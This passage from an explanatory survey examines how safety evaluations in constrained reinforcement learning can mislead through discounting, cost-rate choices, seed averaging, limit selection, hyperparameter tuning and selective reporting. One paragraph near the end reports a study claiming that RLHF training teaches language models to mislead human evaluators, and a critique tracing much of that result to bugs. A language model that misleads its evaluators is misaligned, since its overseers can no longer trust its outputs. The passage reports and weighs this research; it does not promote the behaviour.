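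This guarantees that the chance of harm is at most $\delta$ only if the costs are undiscounted. The paper shows that with discounting, the chance of harm can exceed $\delta$ by an amount that grows with the episode length and with $1-\gamma$. The experiments use discounting anyway because it worked better in practice, but the paper discloses that this weakens the guarantee and gives a stricter constant that restores it.

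The timing of unsafe behavior can make a much larger difference under an ordinary cost limit. Suppose an agent is safe for 500 steps and unsafe for the remaining 500. Its undiscounted cost is 500. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted cost from the start of the episode is about 0.65, which passes even if the researcher has properly converted the limit of 25 to its discounted equivalent of 2.5. An agent that is unsafe for only the first 25 steps has an undiscounted cost of exactly 25, but its discounted cost is about 22, far above the converted limit.

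### The final policy or all of training

Most headline results describe the agent at the end of training. For a simulated robot this is often reasonable, and Wagner and colleagues state explicitly that they care only about the policy someone would deploy. Since a robot that learns in the real world also does damage while practicing, Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate too:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{sum of all costs during training}}{\text{number of steps during training}}$$

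With 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25, the average training episode satisfies the constraint if $\rho_c \le 0.025$. Ray and colleagues prefer this cost rate to counting only the cost above the limit, since each unsafe step typically carries the same risk whether or not the agent has already reached the limit. They also acknowledge that widely varying costs can produce the same rate as steady ones, and that lower costs later in a long run can offset a bad start.

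The second weakness means a researcher can lower the cost rate by training for longer. Suppose an agent is unsafe on 10% of steps for the first 2 million steps and on 1% afterwards. After 10 million steps the cost rate is 0.028, which fails. After 20 million it is 0.019, which passes, although the agent took more unsafe steps in total.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, give an example where the two kinds of measure disagree. On the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, CPO had by far the lowest cost rate of five methods, 0.01, and was the only one below 0.025. But its final policies had an average cost of 42.6, well over the limit of 25, while TRPO-Lagrangian came closest to the limit at 27.1 despite a cost rate of 0.05. The final figures come from 10 test episodes and three seeds, so they are imprecise. The average over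 the worse half of CPO's episodes was 85.2, exactly twice the overall mean, so the better half must have had no cost. CPO's results are therefore much like those of the erratic agent above.

Measures with similar names can cover different parts of training. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the "violation rate" is the share of training episodes that break the constraint. In *CSPO* (2026), the "violation frequency" is the share of training epochs whose average cost exceeds the limit, counted only after the first 30% of the training budget. If the erratic agent behaved the same way throughout training, with 100 such episodes in every epoch, the first measure would be 10% and the second would be 0. Leaving out the start is defensible because nearly every agent is unsafe before it has learned anything, but the start may also be the most dangerous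 period.

The choice of what counts as training can matter even more. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots with the help of a recovery controller, a separate policy that takes over when the robot is losing its balance. Compared with standard PPO, their method reduced falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 on three robots. These figures exclude the many falls that occurred while the recovery controllers were being trained. Counting all of those falls against a single training run reduces the factors to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. The abstract gives the larger figures and states that they assume a recovery controller is already available, while the discussion gives the smaller ones. Someone quoting the abstract could easily omit that condition. The larger figures are fair for a team that already has a controller, and reusing one across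 many runs spreads the falls from its training over all of them.

### Unsafe steps in a row

Eckel and colleagues object that none of the usual measures distinguish between many brief mistakes and one long one. They propose a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. For each batch of training episodes they compute

$$\text{MCC} = \max_{\tau} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}$$

where $m_\tau$ is the longest such run in episode $\tau$ and $l_\tau$ is the length of the episode. They then average over the batches, and in their results they include only the worst 10% of batches in each third of training. Dividing by the length also helps with robots whose episodes end when they fall, since a robot that falls quickly has little time to accumulate cost.

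On the new safety measure, where lower scores are safer, CPO scored 0.20 and WCSAC scored 0.50 in the final third of training on one task, although both had a cost rate of 0.11. On another task, SAC-Lagrangian looked safer than TRPO-Lagrangian, with scores of 0.21 and 0.58 in the final third, even though its final cost was 182 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 75.

The second comparison is less reliable than the first. A batch contained 20 episodes for TRPO-Lagrangian and only one for SAC-Lagrangian, and the maximum of 20 episodes tends to be higher than the value for a single episode. The same effect tends to raise CPO's score relative to WCSAC's in the first comparison, where CPO's batches had 10 episodes and WCSAC's had one, but CPO still scored lower.

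An agent can also have a low score and still be unsafe. In three of the tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to take the shortest path, straight through the forbidden area. It had the lowest scores late in training, but its final cost was at least 9, against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading their measure together with the cost curve.

### An average over seeds or a share of safe seeds

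Researchers usually train several agents with different seeds and average their costs. On one task with a cost limit of 5, WCSAC's final cost averaged 3.49 over three seeds, which passes. But Eckel and colleagues point out that in some runs the agent ignored the forbidden area, while other runs had no cost. If at least one of the three runs had a cost of 0, the other two totaled about 10.5, so at least one was over the limit. Reporting that at most two of the three runs satisfied the constraint would have given a very different impression.

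Measuring the worst episodes doesn't solve this problem if the researcher measures them separately for each seed and then averages the results. For WCSAC, the average over the worse half of episodes was 3.64, barely above the mean, because the differences were between runs and not between episodes of the same run.

The better summary depends on a team's plans. A team that will train several agents, test them all and deploy the best one can tolerate some failed runs, but a team that can train only one agent needs to know how often training fails.

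### Moving the limit

Most results cover only one limit. Liu and colleagues tested their SGPC methods and five baselines at three. They trained separate agents for each limit, so a lower cost in a later column reflects a different policy. These are the average costs on the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot:

| Method | Trained for a limit of 25 | Trained for 15 | Trained for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
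| SAC-Lagrangian | 21.3 | 11.7 | 5.1 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 24.1 | 15.8 | 4.1 |
| SAC-PID | 26.5 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| TD3-PID | 23.1 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| CVPO | 24.9 | 17.8 | 7.3 |
| SAC-SGPC | 12.6 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| TD3-SGPC | 9.6 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

Six of the seven methods satisfy a limit of 25. Only the two SGPC agents would pass if the same agents were judged by a limit of 15, but this would be unfair to the others, which were trained with a limit of 25 and used most of it. When Liu and colleagues trained new agents for a limit of 15, five methods passed. A stricter limit should therefore apply during both training and testing, unless the question is how an existing agent would do under a new limit.

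A method that passes at one limit may fail at a looser one. On a task with a hopping robot, TD3-Lagrangian had an average cost of 72.9 when trained for a limit of 25, 7.3 for a limit of 15 and 390 for a limit of 5. A paper that tested only the limit of 15 would have reported that the method satisfies the constraint. With five seeds, chance may explain part of this, and so may the interaction between the limit and the Lagrange multiplier. The two SGPC methods met the limit in every combination of task and limit that Liu and colleagues tried, which is much stronger evidence than a pass at 25 alone.

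Wagner and colleagues argue that the limit for serious harms should be 0, because no number of collisions with a person is acceptable and a positive limit confuses what the designer wants with a setting that helps the algorithm learn. They retrained the baselines with a limit of 15 and found that on the easier tasks the agents became significantly less safe without earning much more reward.

A limit of 0 is persuasive as a goal but less so as a way to compare methods. Most of the baselines were designed for positive limits. With a limit of 0, the Lagrange multiplier can never decrease, as Wagner and colleagues note, so a Lagrangian method may become far too cautious. A limit of 0 also gives no way to rank agents that all exceed it. On the level 2 Goal task, SB-TRPO itself was free of cost in only 68% of episodes.

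To rank the methods, Wagner and colleagues use "safe reward," the average reward after setting the reward of every episode with any cost to zero:

$$\text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i R_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[C_i = 0]$$

where $R_i$ is the total reward in episode $i$. They highlight the best safe reward only among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%. On the level 2 Goal task a baseline called FOCOPS had a safe reward of 2.2, compared with 1.6 for SB-TRPO, but its safety probability was 34%. With a cutoff of 30% FOCOPS would have won. The researchers state the cutoff directly above the results and give every method's numbers, so a reader who prefers another cutoff can apply it.

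### Safety measures that depend on success

Daneshmand and colleagues count how many times a robot falls before it succeeds at its task, because a robot that stands still never falls. They define success as reaching a certain reward, so the safety result depends on the reward they choose, even though that choice has nothing to do with safety.

Daneshmand and colleagues count a run as successful only if the smoothed reward reaches the bar and stays there for a set period. An appendix reports what would happen without the second condition. On the Go1, a four-legged robot, standard PPO would succeed in 10 of 10 runs instead of 5. SafeExplorer's falls before success would drop from 154 to 120. They kept the stricter rule for a good reason, since a single noisy evaluation can push the reward over the bar. Disclosing the alternative lets readers see how much the results depend on that choice.

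The success threshold also affects how methods compare, so a paper that reports only one threshold could support different conclusions about SafeExplorer. On the HalfCheetah robot, SafeExplorer reached the main threshold of 4,800 in only 3 of 10 runs. The researchers refused to lower it, arguing that changing a threshold after seeing an unflattering result defeats its purpose, and instead reported results for seven thresholds. At the lowest, 2,400, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in all 10 runs with about one fall, while SafeExplorer succeeded in 9 with about eight falls. From 2,850 upward, no method had both a higher success rate and fewer falls than SafeExplorer.

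### Limits that move with a baseline

Designers sometimes base a limit on another agent's behavior. In a running task, for example, they might train an agent without any constraint, measure its speed, and forbid speeds above half of that. This is convenient when a simulated robot has no natural speed limit, and it makes the constraint demanding for robots of very different sizes.

The speed limit is half the unconstrained agent's speed, so it changes when someone retrains that agent. If the agent runs at 3 meters per second, the limit is 1.5, and a robot running at 1.8 is unsafe on every step. If better settings or longer training raise the unconstrained agent's speed to 4 meters per second, the limit becomes 2, and the same robot is safe. Two papers can therefore both specify "half the unconstrained speed" and "a cost limit of 25" but use different rules, because the speed limit determines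 which steps count as unsafe and the cost limit determines how many of them are acceptable.

Scores that divide by a baseline's cost have a similar weakness. Ray and colleagues used unconstrained PPO, which ignores safety, as the baseline, and this made CPO look slightly more dangerous than an agent that ignores safety on the Doggo robot. CPO builds on TRPO, so unconstrained TRPO would have been an equally natural baseline. Dividing CPO's normalized violation by TRPO's gives about 0.7, so CPO would have looked safer than that baseline.

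The remedy is to measure the baseline once and publish the limit as a fixed number, such as 1.5 meters per second. Later researchers can use that number without retraining the baseline.

### Choosing a limit for the application

Researchers need not all use a cost limit of 25. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out that whether a slightly higher cost is acceptable in exchange for more reward depends on the task. Wagner and colleagues argue for a limit of 0 but accept positive limits for costs such as battery use or wear. A limit based on the application is easier to defend than one taken from a 2019 experiment with simulated robots.

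Suppose a warehouse can tolerate one collision in 10,000 trips. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the trip, the limit is 0.0001 per episode. To show that an agent meets this limit, the warehouse would need roughly 30,000 trips without a collision, because after $n$ trips with none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Liu and colleagues ran 500 test episodes per method, which is a lot for this field. Even 500 episodes without any cost would only have shown that the rate was probably below 0.6%.

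A researcher who chooses a cost limit should state it in the same sentence as the result, with its units and whether costs are discounted. The researcher should also explain where the limit came from, whether it was fixed before the results were known, and whether each method was trained to meet it or only tested against it. If the benchmark has a usual limit, the researcher should report results for that limit too.

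The most useful thing to publish is the cost of every test episode, labeled by seed. The file is tiny, and anyone can use it to compute the mean, the share of episodes over any limit, the worst 10% and the number of safe seeds. A reader who disagrees with the researcher's limit could then apply a different one without retraining the agents.

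## Hyperparameters and tuning effort

Two teams that choose different hyperparameters can disagree about whether a method is safe, even if they test it in the same environment with the same cost limit and safety measure. This is easiest to see in methods with a Lagrange multiplier, where two or three settings control how quickly and how strongly the agent reacts to the cost it incurs.

### Updating the Lagrange multiplier

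A Lagrangian method is a small addition to ordinary reinforcement learning. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of the software library mentioned earlier, describes a loop with three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its average cost per episode, $J_C$.
2. Change the policy so that it earns more reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
3. Change $\lambda$ by the rule

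$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\right)$$

and return to the first step. The step size $\eta$ determines how far $\lambda$ moves when the cost is above or below the limit $d$. The maximum keeps $\lambda$ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for being unsafe.

The researcher has to choose $\eta$ and the starting value of $\lambda$. To see their effect in a simplified example, suppose the limit is 25 and the agent responds to each new $\lambda$ immediately, with a cost of $75/(1+\lambda)$. Its cost is then 75 when $\lambda = 0$ and exactly meets the limit when $\lambda = 2$.

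When $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta = 0.02$, the first cost is 50 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by $0.02 \times 50 = 1$ and the cost falls to 37.5. The cost is still 12.5 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by another 0.25 and the cost falls to 33.3. With $\eta = 0.3$, the first update raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 15, and the cost falls to 4.7. The table continues both runs and adds one that starts at $\lambda = 10$.

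| Settings | Cost at the start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | After 9 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0, $\eta = 0.02$ | 75 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 31.0 | 26.5 | 26.2 |
| Start at 10, $\eta = 0.02$ | 6.8 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Start at 0, $\eta = 0.3$ | 75 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 16.0 | 13.0 | 34.7 |

The first agent approaches the limit from above and fails every check, even though it ends up very close. The second approaches it from below and passes every check, but it uses less than half of the permitted cost and presumably gives up reward as a result. These two agents differ only in the starting value of $\lambda$. The third alternates between failing and passing from the fourth update onward, so the verdict depends on whether the researcher stops after an odd or an even number of updates.

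Real training is messier because the agent takes a while to respond to a new $\lambda$ and the measured cost is noisy. But the OmniSafe documentation warns of the same problems. A large starting value or step size can leave the agent with little reward, small ones can lead to violations, and different tasks need different settings. The library also lets users choose the optimizer that updates $\lambda$. Some optimizers rescale each step based on earlier ones, so $\lambda$ can move by different amounts in two papers that report the same $\eta$.

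A popular alternative borrows PID control from engineering. It sets $\lambda$ from a weighted sum of the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the latest rise in cost. This can dampen the swings, but the researcher has to choose three weights instead of one step size.

### How strict is a limit of 25?

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) measures how much these choices matter. Its March 2026 revision covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four (level 1 of Circle, Goal, Button and Push), the Point robot navigates an arena. In the other four (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), a simulated walking robot has to move quickly without exceeding a speed limit.

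They first trained agents with $\lambda$ fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10, instead of updating it during training. For each value, they averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training and plotted one against the other. The resulting empirical Pareto frontier shows roughly how much return an agent can earn at each level of cost. A slightly stricter cost limit greatly reduces return where the curve is steep, but where it is flat, the agent can be much safer with almost no loss of return.

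The slope varies both between and within tasks. On Circle, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and flat above it. On Button, it is close to a straight line. On Hopper, it is steep up to about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and steep again after that. A limit of 25 is therefore severe in one task and mild in another. The value of $\lambda$ that just meets a given limit also differs between tasks.

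Spoor and colleagues then compared three ways of setting $\lambda$: a fixed value read off the earlier results for each limit, the update rule above (with a start at 1 and $\eta = 0.035$), and PID control. They trained each at two limits per task. With 10 seeds for everything, the total was $8 \times (25 + 3 \times 2) \times 10 = 2{,}480$ runs. These are the average costs on the navigation tasks:

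| Task | Fixed λ, limit 10 | Update rule, limit 10 | PID, limit 10 | Fixed λ, limit 25 | Update rule, limit 25 | PID, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Goal | 8.5 | 9.1 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Button | 11.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Push | 11.9 | 8.9 | 10.7 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 20.4 |

At a limit of 10, the update rule passes on all four tasks and PID control on one. At a limit of 25, the update rule passes on one and PID control on three. If a paper used only one of these limits, the choice of limit would determine which method it recommended for safety.

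The two methods look less alike when their violations are compared by size. The update rule's three failures at a limit of 25 were all within 2 of the limit, less than the standard deviation between runs. PID control exceeded the limit of 10 by 17.5 on Goal. Its agents had almost the same cost on that task whether they were trained with a limit of 10 or 25, which suggests that the limit had little effect.

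The PID coefficients may be the reason. Spoor and colleagues used a single configuration, with coefficients of 0.0001 for both the current and the accumulated excess and 0 for the third term. According to the formulas in the paper, the ordinary rule raises $\lambda$ 350 times as much per update for a given excess as PID's accumulated term does. Larger coefficients might well have kept the cost on Goal under 10. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore other configurations, so these results are better evidence about a common way of configuring PID control than about PID control in general.

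Reporting cost without return would be misleading. With the update rule, tightening the limit on Goal from 25 to 10 cut the return from 22.8 to 6.6. On Hopper, loosening the limit from 25 to 400 raised the cost from 24.5 to 357.8 and left the return at 1,683. On Ant, the fixed $\lambda$ for a limit of 25 had an average cost of only 0.5, but its average return was −2,602, compared with more than 3,300 for the other two.

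Even a $\lambda$ chosen from the whole curve could produce a cost far from the intended limit. The values chosen for a limit of 25 produced costs of 4.8 on Circle and 14.1 on Button. Spoor and colleagues attribute the Button discrepancy to the smoothing of their curves. Their values of $\lambda$ also don't carry over directly to other code, because they rescaled the policy updates so that reward and cost have equal influence at $\lambda = 1$ in every task. An early test on Circle with a different learning algorithm, SAC, produced a differently shaped curve.

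Their main advice is to test each method at several limits, chosen from both steep and flat parts of the curve. For example, they recommend 15 and 40 for Goal, 50 and 150 for Button, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper. Their recommended limits don't include the usual limit of 25 for any of the eight tasks.

### One method tuned, the others at their defaults

Comparisons between methods also depend on which methods were tuned. CAL, the method Wu and colleagues tested on the modified Safety Gym tasks, is a well-documented example. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the unequal settings in an appendix and includes an experiment on whether they matter.

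On most tasks, CAL makes 20 updates from its stored experience for every step the agent takes in the environment (10 on Humanoid and 40 on HalfCheetah). The baselines mostly used their default numbers of updates, which are lower. Over 200,000 steps, 20 updates per step add up to 4 million, while a method that makes one per step makes 200,000 updates from the same amount of experience.

Wu and colleagues also adjusted CAL to individual tasks. The method trains several predictors of future cost and uses their average plus $k$ standard deviations, so a larger $k$ makes the agent more cautious. They set $k$ to 0.5 everywhere except on Push, where it is 0.8. A second setting, $c$, makes the penalty react immediately when the predicted cost differs from the limit:

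$$\tilde{\lambda} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda + c\,(\hat{Q}_c - d)\right)$$

where $\hat{Q}_c$ is the cautious prediction and $\tilde{\lambda}$ is the weight on cost that the policy actually learns with. The value of $c$ is 10 on most tasks, 100 on Ant, and 1,000 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. If the prediction is 0.1 over the limit, the weight goes up by 1 in the first case and by 100 in the last.

These settings matter for the safety claim. When Wu and colleagues set $k$ to 0, CAL did not end up with a safe policy on two of the Button tasks. When they set $c$ to 0, the cost fluctuated severely. They list the values they chose but not the ranges they searched, so a reader can't tell how much tuning they did.

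Wu and colleagues put some effort into the baselines. SAC-PIDLag also made 20 updates per step on the level 2 Button task. The 2022 paper on CVPO had no results for the walking robots, so they tuned CVPO for those tasks. Otherwise they mostly kept the settings from each method's official code. This is common practice and easy to defend, since the original developers at least chose those settings themselves.

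Wu and colleagues also tested whether the baselines would do just as well with more updates. They ran CAL and the off-policy baselines with 1, 10 and 20 updates per step on Hopper and the level 2 Button task. More updates increased the baselines' reward but didn't bring their costs under control. They conclude that being able to benefit from so many updates is one of CAL's advantages.

This is a good answer about safety, but it is less reassuring about sample efficiency. If extra updates raise the baselines' reward, then part of CAL's lead in reward per step probably came from its extra updates. The experiment also changed only one setting and covered only two tasks. A baseline whose multiplier settings work at one update per step may need different ones at 20, because the policy changes much more between batches of experience. It is still unclear whether fully tuned baselines would violate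 the limit.

### Earlier warnings from reinforcement learning

Researchers had documented these problems in reward measurements long before anyone studied them in safety measurements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) trained four standard algorithms on simulated robots for 2 million steps, with five seeds per setting, and changed one thing at a time.

Among other things, they varied the codebase, running TRPO from three sources with the same hyperparameters. On HalfCheetah, the average return was 1,939 with the original code, 834 with rllab and 205 with OpenAI's Baselines library. On Hopper, the OpenAI version had the highest return, 2,828. A researcher comparing a new method with "TRPO" on HalfCheetah could therefore have changed the baseline's return more than ninefold by using a different version. The gap between the two implementations of PPO-Lagrangian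 described earlier, one over the cost limit and one under it, may be the same problem in a safety setting.

The size of the neural network had an even larger effect. PPO had a return of 2,790 on Hopper with two layers of 64 units, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Henderson and colleagues found that each update changed the larger network's policy about 33 times as much, and suggest that it would need a different learning rate or clipping range to compensate. TRPO improved slightly with the same change. Identical settings can therefore make a comparison quite unfair, since someone who gave every method the larger network would have concluded that PPO doesn't work on Hopper.

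Henderson and colleagues also note that papers often don't report the range of values they searched. (Chance was a further problem: two groups of five runs with identical settings gave significantly different results.)

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) examines why PPO does better than TRPO, the method it was meant to improve on. PPO's advantage was usually credited to clipping, a rule in its objective that discourages large changes to the policy. The standard PPO code also contained nine details that the PPO paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards, normalizing the agent's observations and gradually lowering the learning rate.

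To separate the two explanations, Engstrom and colleagues built the missing combinations, PPO without the extra details and TRPO with them. They tuned the hyperparameters of every version and trained at least 80 agents for each result.

| Average return | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
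| TRPO with the extra details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Hopper, the details add about 370 to PPO and 420 to TRPO, while switching from TRPO to PPO adds at most about 100. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beats PPO. On all three robots, PPO with such details but no clipping also did better than PPO with clipping but no details. So most of the improvement credited to the algorithm came from its code. Each result is based on 80 agents, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

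*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) provides further evidence from more than 250,000 experiments on design choices in five environments. The distribution of the agent's actions before training was surprisingly important. The paper also notes that Tucker and colleagues traced the gains from a supposed improvement in policy gradient methods to implementation details.

None of these studies measured safety, but one of the details, reward scaling, directly affects it. If the code divides rewards by 10 and leaves costs alone, the agent maximizes $r/10 - \lambda c$, which leads to the same behavior as maximizing $r - 10\lambda c$. A starting value of $\lambda = 1$ then makes the agent as cautious as $\lambda = 10$ did before the change. OmniSafe has separate switches for normalizing rewards and costs, so two researchers can report the same starting $\lambda$ and begin training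 with very different levels of caution. The update rule will eventually correct for this, but the experiment may end first, as in the example above.

### What 160,000 training runs add

The largest recent study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae et al., 2026), suggests that better habits haven't solved the problem. It covers 162,864 policies trained with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. The policies were trained offline, from stored data without acting in the environment, and scored on return, so the results don't transfer directly to constrained reinforcement learning.

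The tuned agents scored substantially higher than runs of the original code at the published or closest available settings, and tuning also changed the ranking of the algorithms. On 49 datasets, for example, the algorithm IQL moved ahead of another, BCQ. Plain imitation of the stored behavior, which was often near the bottom of earlier rankings, moved to the middle on continuous-control tasks.

How much tuning is enough depends on what the results will be used to show. In searches of 200 trials per algorithm and dataset, most of the gain on continuous-control tasks came in the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A team can therefore find excellent settings for its own method well before it has searched enough to say which method is best.

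Omi and colleagues also found that results varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after they removed outliers. Running more seeds is the standard remedy for unreliable results, but with a badly chosen setting it only gives a more precise estimate of that setting's performance. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so seeds matter relatively more once a researcher has tuned the hyperparameters properly.

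If a researcher tuned one of two equally good methods and left the other at its defaults, the tuned method could look twice as good. Six algorithms averaged 0.47 with a popular library's default settings and 0.93 after full tuning, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the policy that produced the data. These averages leave out the top and bottom quarters of scores.

Using better defaults takes less compute than full tuning. Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of trials from other environments and used the median value of each hyperparameter as a new default. These defaults scored 0.70 on environments that weren't used to choose them, which is about half of the benefit of tuning, without any search on those environments. They don't replace a search, though, because the most important hyperparameter often changes from one environment to the next. The learning rate, which people usually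 tune first, wasn't the most important one for several of the algorithms.

The choice of datasets could also change the winner. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first in about 25% of random selections of 10 datasets and about 15% of random selections of 20. Omi and colleagues could put any of three algorithms first by searching through such selections.

### Understated baselines in language-model research

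Baselines can also look bad because of how researchers test them. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on using reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of language models. Some reported striking gains, even from random rewards or a single training example. Most reported scores for the model before reinforcement learning that were well below those in the official Qwen releases or in standardized evaluations such as *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly.

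The causes were mundane. The starting model needs a suitable prompt and sampling temperature, and the scoring code has to recognize its answers. If a model solves a problem but writes the answer in an unexpected format, it gets no credit, and training can then raise the score just by teaching the format. Chandak and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how much most of these methods improve reasoning, not that they fail to improve it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the finding more strongly, as a failed attempt to replicate the gains, so corrections can evidently become exaggerated when people repeat them, as the original claims can.

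The problem also occurs outside language model research. The same 2026 paper cites McGreivy and Hakim's review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solves certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them (79%), the comparison was unfair to the standard methods.

Poor experimental setups can make AI look more dangerous as well as less. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented at a 2025 conference, argued that training on human feedback can unintentionally teach models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and attributed much of the result to major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. This weakens the original paper's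 evidence, but one corrected experiment doesn't settle whether such training can teach models to mislead.

### What a fair comparison requires

Every method in a comparison should have the same opportunity for tuning, though it isn't obvious how to measure that. If each method gets the same number of trials, one with many hyperparameters is at a disadvantage, and one that makes 20 updates per step uses far more computing time. If each gets the same computing time, the method with more updates gets fewer trials. Either rule is defensible if the researcher states it in advance. Neither accounts for the months of informal adjustment that a team has usually put into its own method, so the paper should also give a rough count of those runs. As a minimum check, Henderson and colleagues recommend confirming that each baseline at least matches its originally published performance.

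Equal tuning takes a lot of compute, but it is possible. A run in the experiments by Spoor and colleagues took about 23 CPU core-hours. Giving five methods 25 trials each on eight tasks would take 1,000 runs, or 23,000 core-hours. That is about two months on a 16-core machine and less than half of what their study used. A team without that much compute could tune on two or three tasks and use the resulting settings on the rest.

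Researchers should also report how they tuned hyperparameters. Omi and colleagues ask for the range searched for each hyperparameter, the search procedure, the number of trials, the rule for choosing the final settings, and the hyperparameters to which the results are most sensitive. For Lagrangian methods, the list should include the starting value of $\lambda$, the step size and optimizer, and any scaling of rewards or costs. If settings differ between tasks, researchers should say whether they also tuned the baselines separately on each task.

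The rule for choosing hyperparameters has to include cost. On the Goal task with a cost limit of 10, the PID agents had a return of 22.3 and a cost of 27.5, while the agents with the ordinary update rule had a return of 6.6 and a cost of 9.1. A search based only on return would pick the PID agents, which exceed the limit. This is a particular problem for baselines, since a researcher who tunes them for return and then reports their violations has largely determined the result. A sensible rule is to choose the setting with the highest return among those that meet the limit or, if none do, the setting with the lowest cost. The search should also use the limit that the paper reports, since the best settings for a limit of 25 may fail at 10.

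Finally, the winning settings need new runs with new seeds. Suppose a researcher tries 50 settings, all of which have a true average cost of 27, and the cost varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3. If the researcher averages three runs per setting, about six of the 50 will appear to meet a limit of 25 by chance. Reporting the tuning runs for any of those six would make an unsafe method look safe. New runs would most likely give an average cost near 27.

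When an agent learns in the real world, its tuning runs are also part of its safety record. If a method needs 50 tuning runs before it works, the robot has trained unsafely 50 times, and a cost rate that covers only the final run leaves out nearly all of that training.

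## Random seeds and selective reporting in research papers

After fixing the environment, the cost limit, the safety measure and the hyperparameters, a researcher still has to decide which results to publish. Training one method with ten seeds produces ten agents, and some will be safer than others. Each agent's cost also changes from one checkpoint (a copy of the agent saved during training) to the next. An unsafe method can therefore produce many results that look safe, and a paper that reports only those will mislead readers even if every number in it is correct.

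### How often an unsafe method passes

Suppose a method has a true mean cost of $\mu = 30$ per episode and the limit is $d = 25$, so the method is unsafe. The cost varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 10$. If the costs follow a normal distribution and the seeds are independent, the average over $n$ seeds falls below the limit with probability

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{d - \mu}{\sigma / \sqrt{n}}\right)$$

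where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With three seeds this is $\Phi(-0.87)$, or about 19%. Now suppose the researcher tries five independent variants of the method, all equally unsafe, and reports the best one. The chance that at least one variant passes is $1 - (1-p)^5$, or about 66%.

| Seeds per variant | One variant passes | At least one of five passes |
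|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 66% |
| 5 | 13% | 51% |
| 10 | 6% | 25% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Researchers can report selectively without being dishonest. For example, a researcher might try five ideas, drop the four that didn't seem to work and write a paper about the fifth. Psychologists know this habit as a source of false positives in their own experiments.

Dropping individual runs is even more effective. If the researcher trains ten agents and reports the three safest, their average cost will typically be about 19, well under the limit. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls this "seed hacking" and asks why anyone shouldn't just pick the best seed. A team that will deploy a single agent can sensibly pick the safest of ten and test it again on new episodes, but the result then describes only that agent. Someone else who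 trains with the same method should still expect a cost of 30.

The chance of a false pass depends heavily on how far the true cost exceeds the limit. If the limit is 25, a method with a true cost of 60 would practically never pass, but one just above 25 would pass almost half the time with any realistic number of seeds, and the best of five such variants would pass about 97% of the time. Such near misses are common because many constrained methods are designed to use up the permitted cost. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe methods on the CRAX benchmark. On four of its tasks (Goal, Reach, Push and Circle), 23 of the 84 average costs were within 0.5 of the limit of 25.

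### What if the costs aren't normal?

The normality assumption is often wrong for reward. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, on 59 simulated control tasks with 100 seeds per task. Only about 32% of the reward distributions were consistent with a normal distribution. Many were skewed, and some had two separate peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, and the usual summary of mean plus or minus one standard deviation didn't cover the failures.

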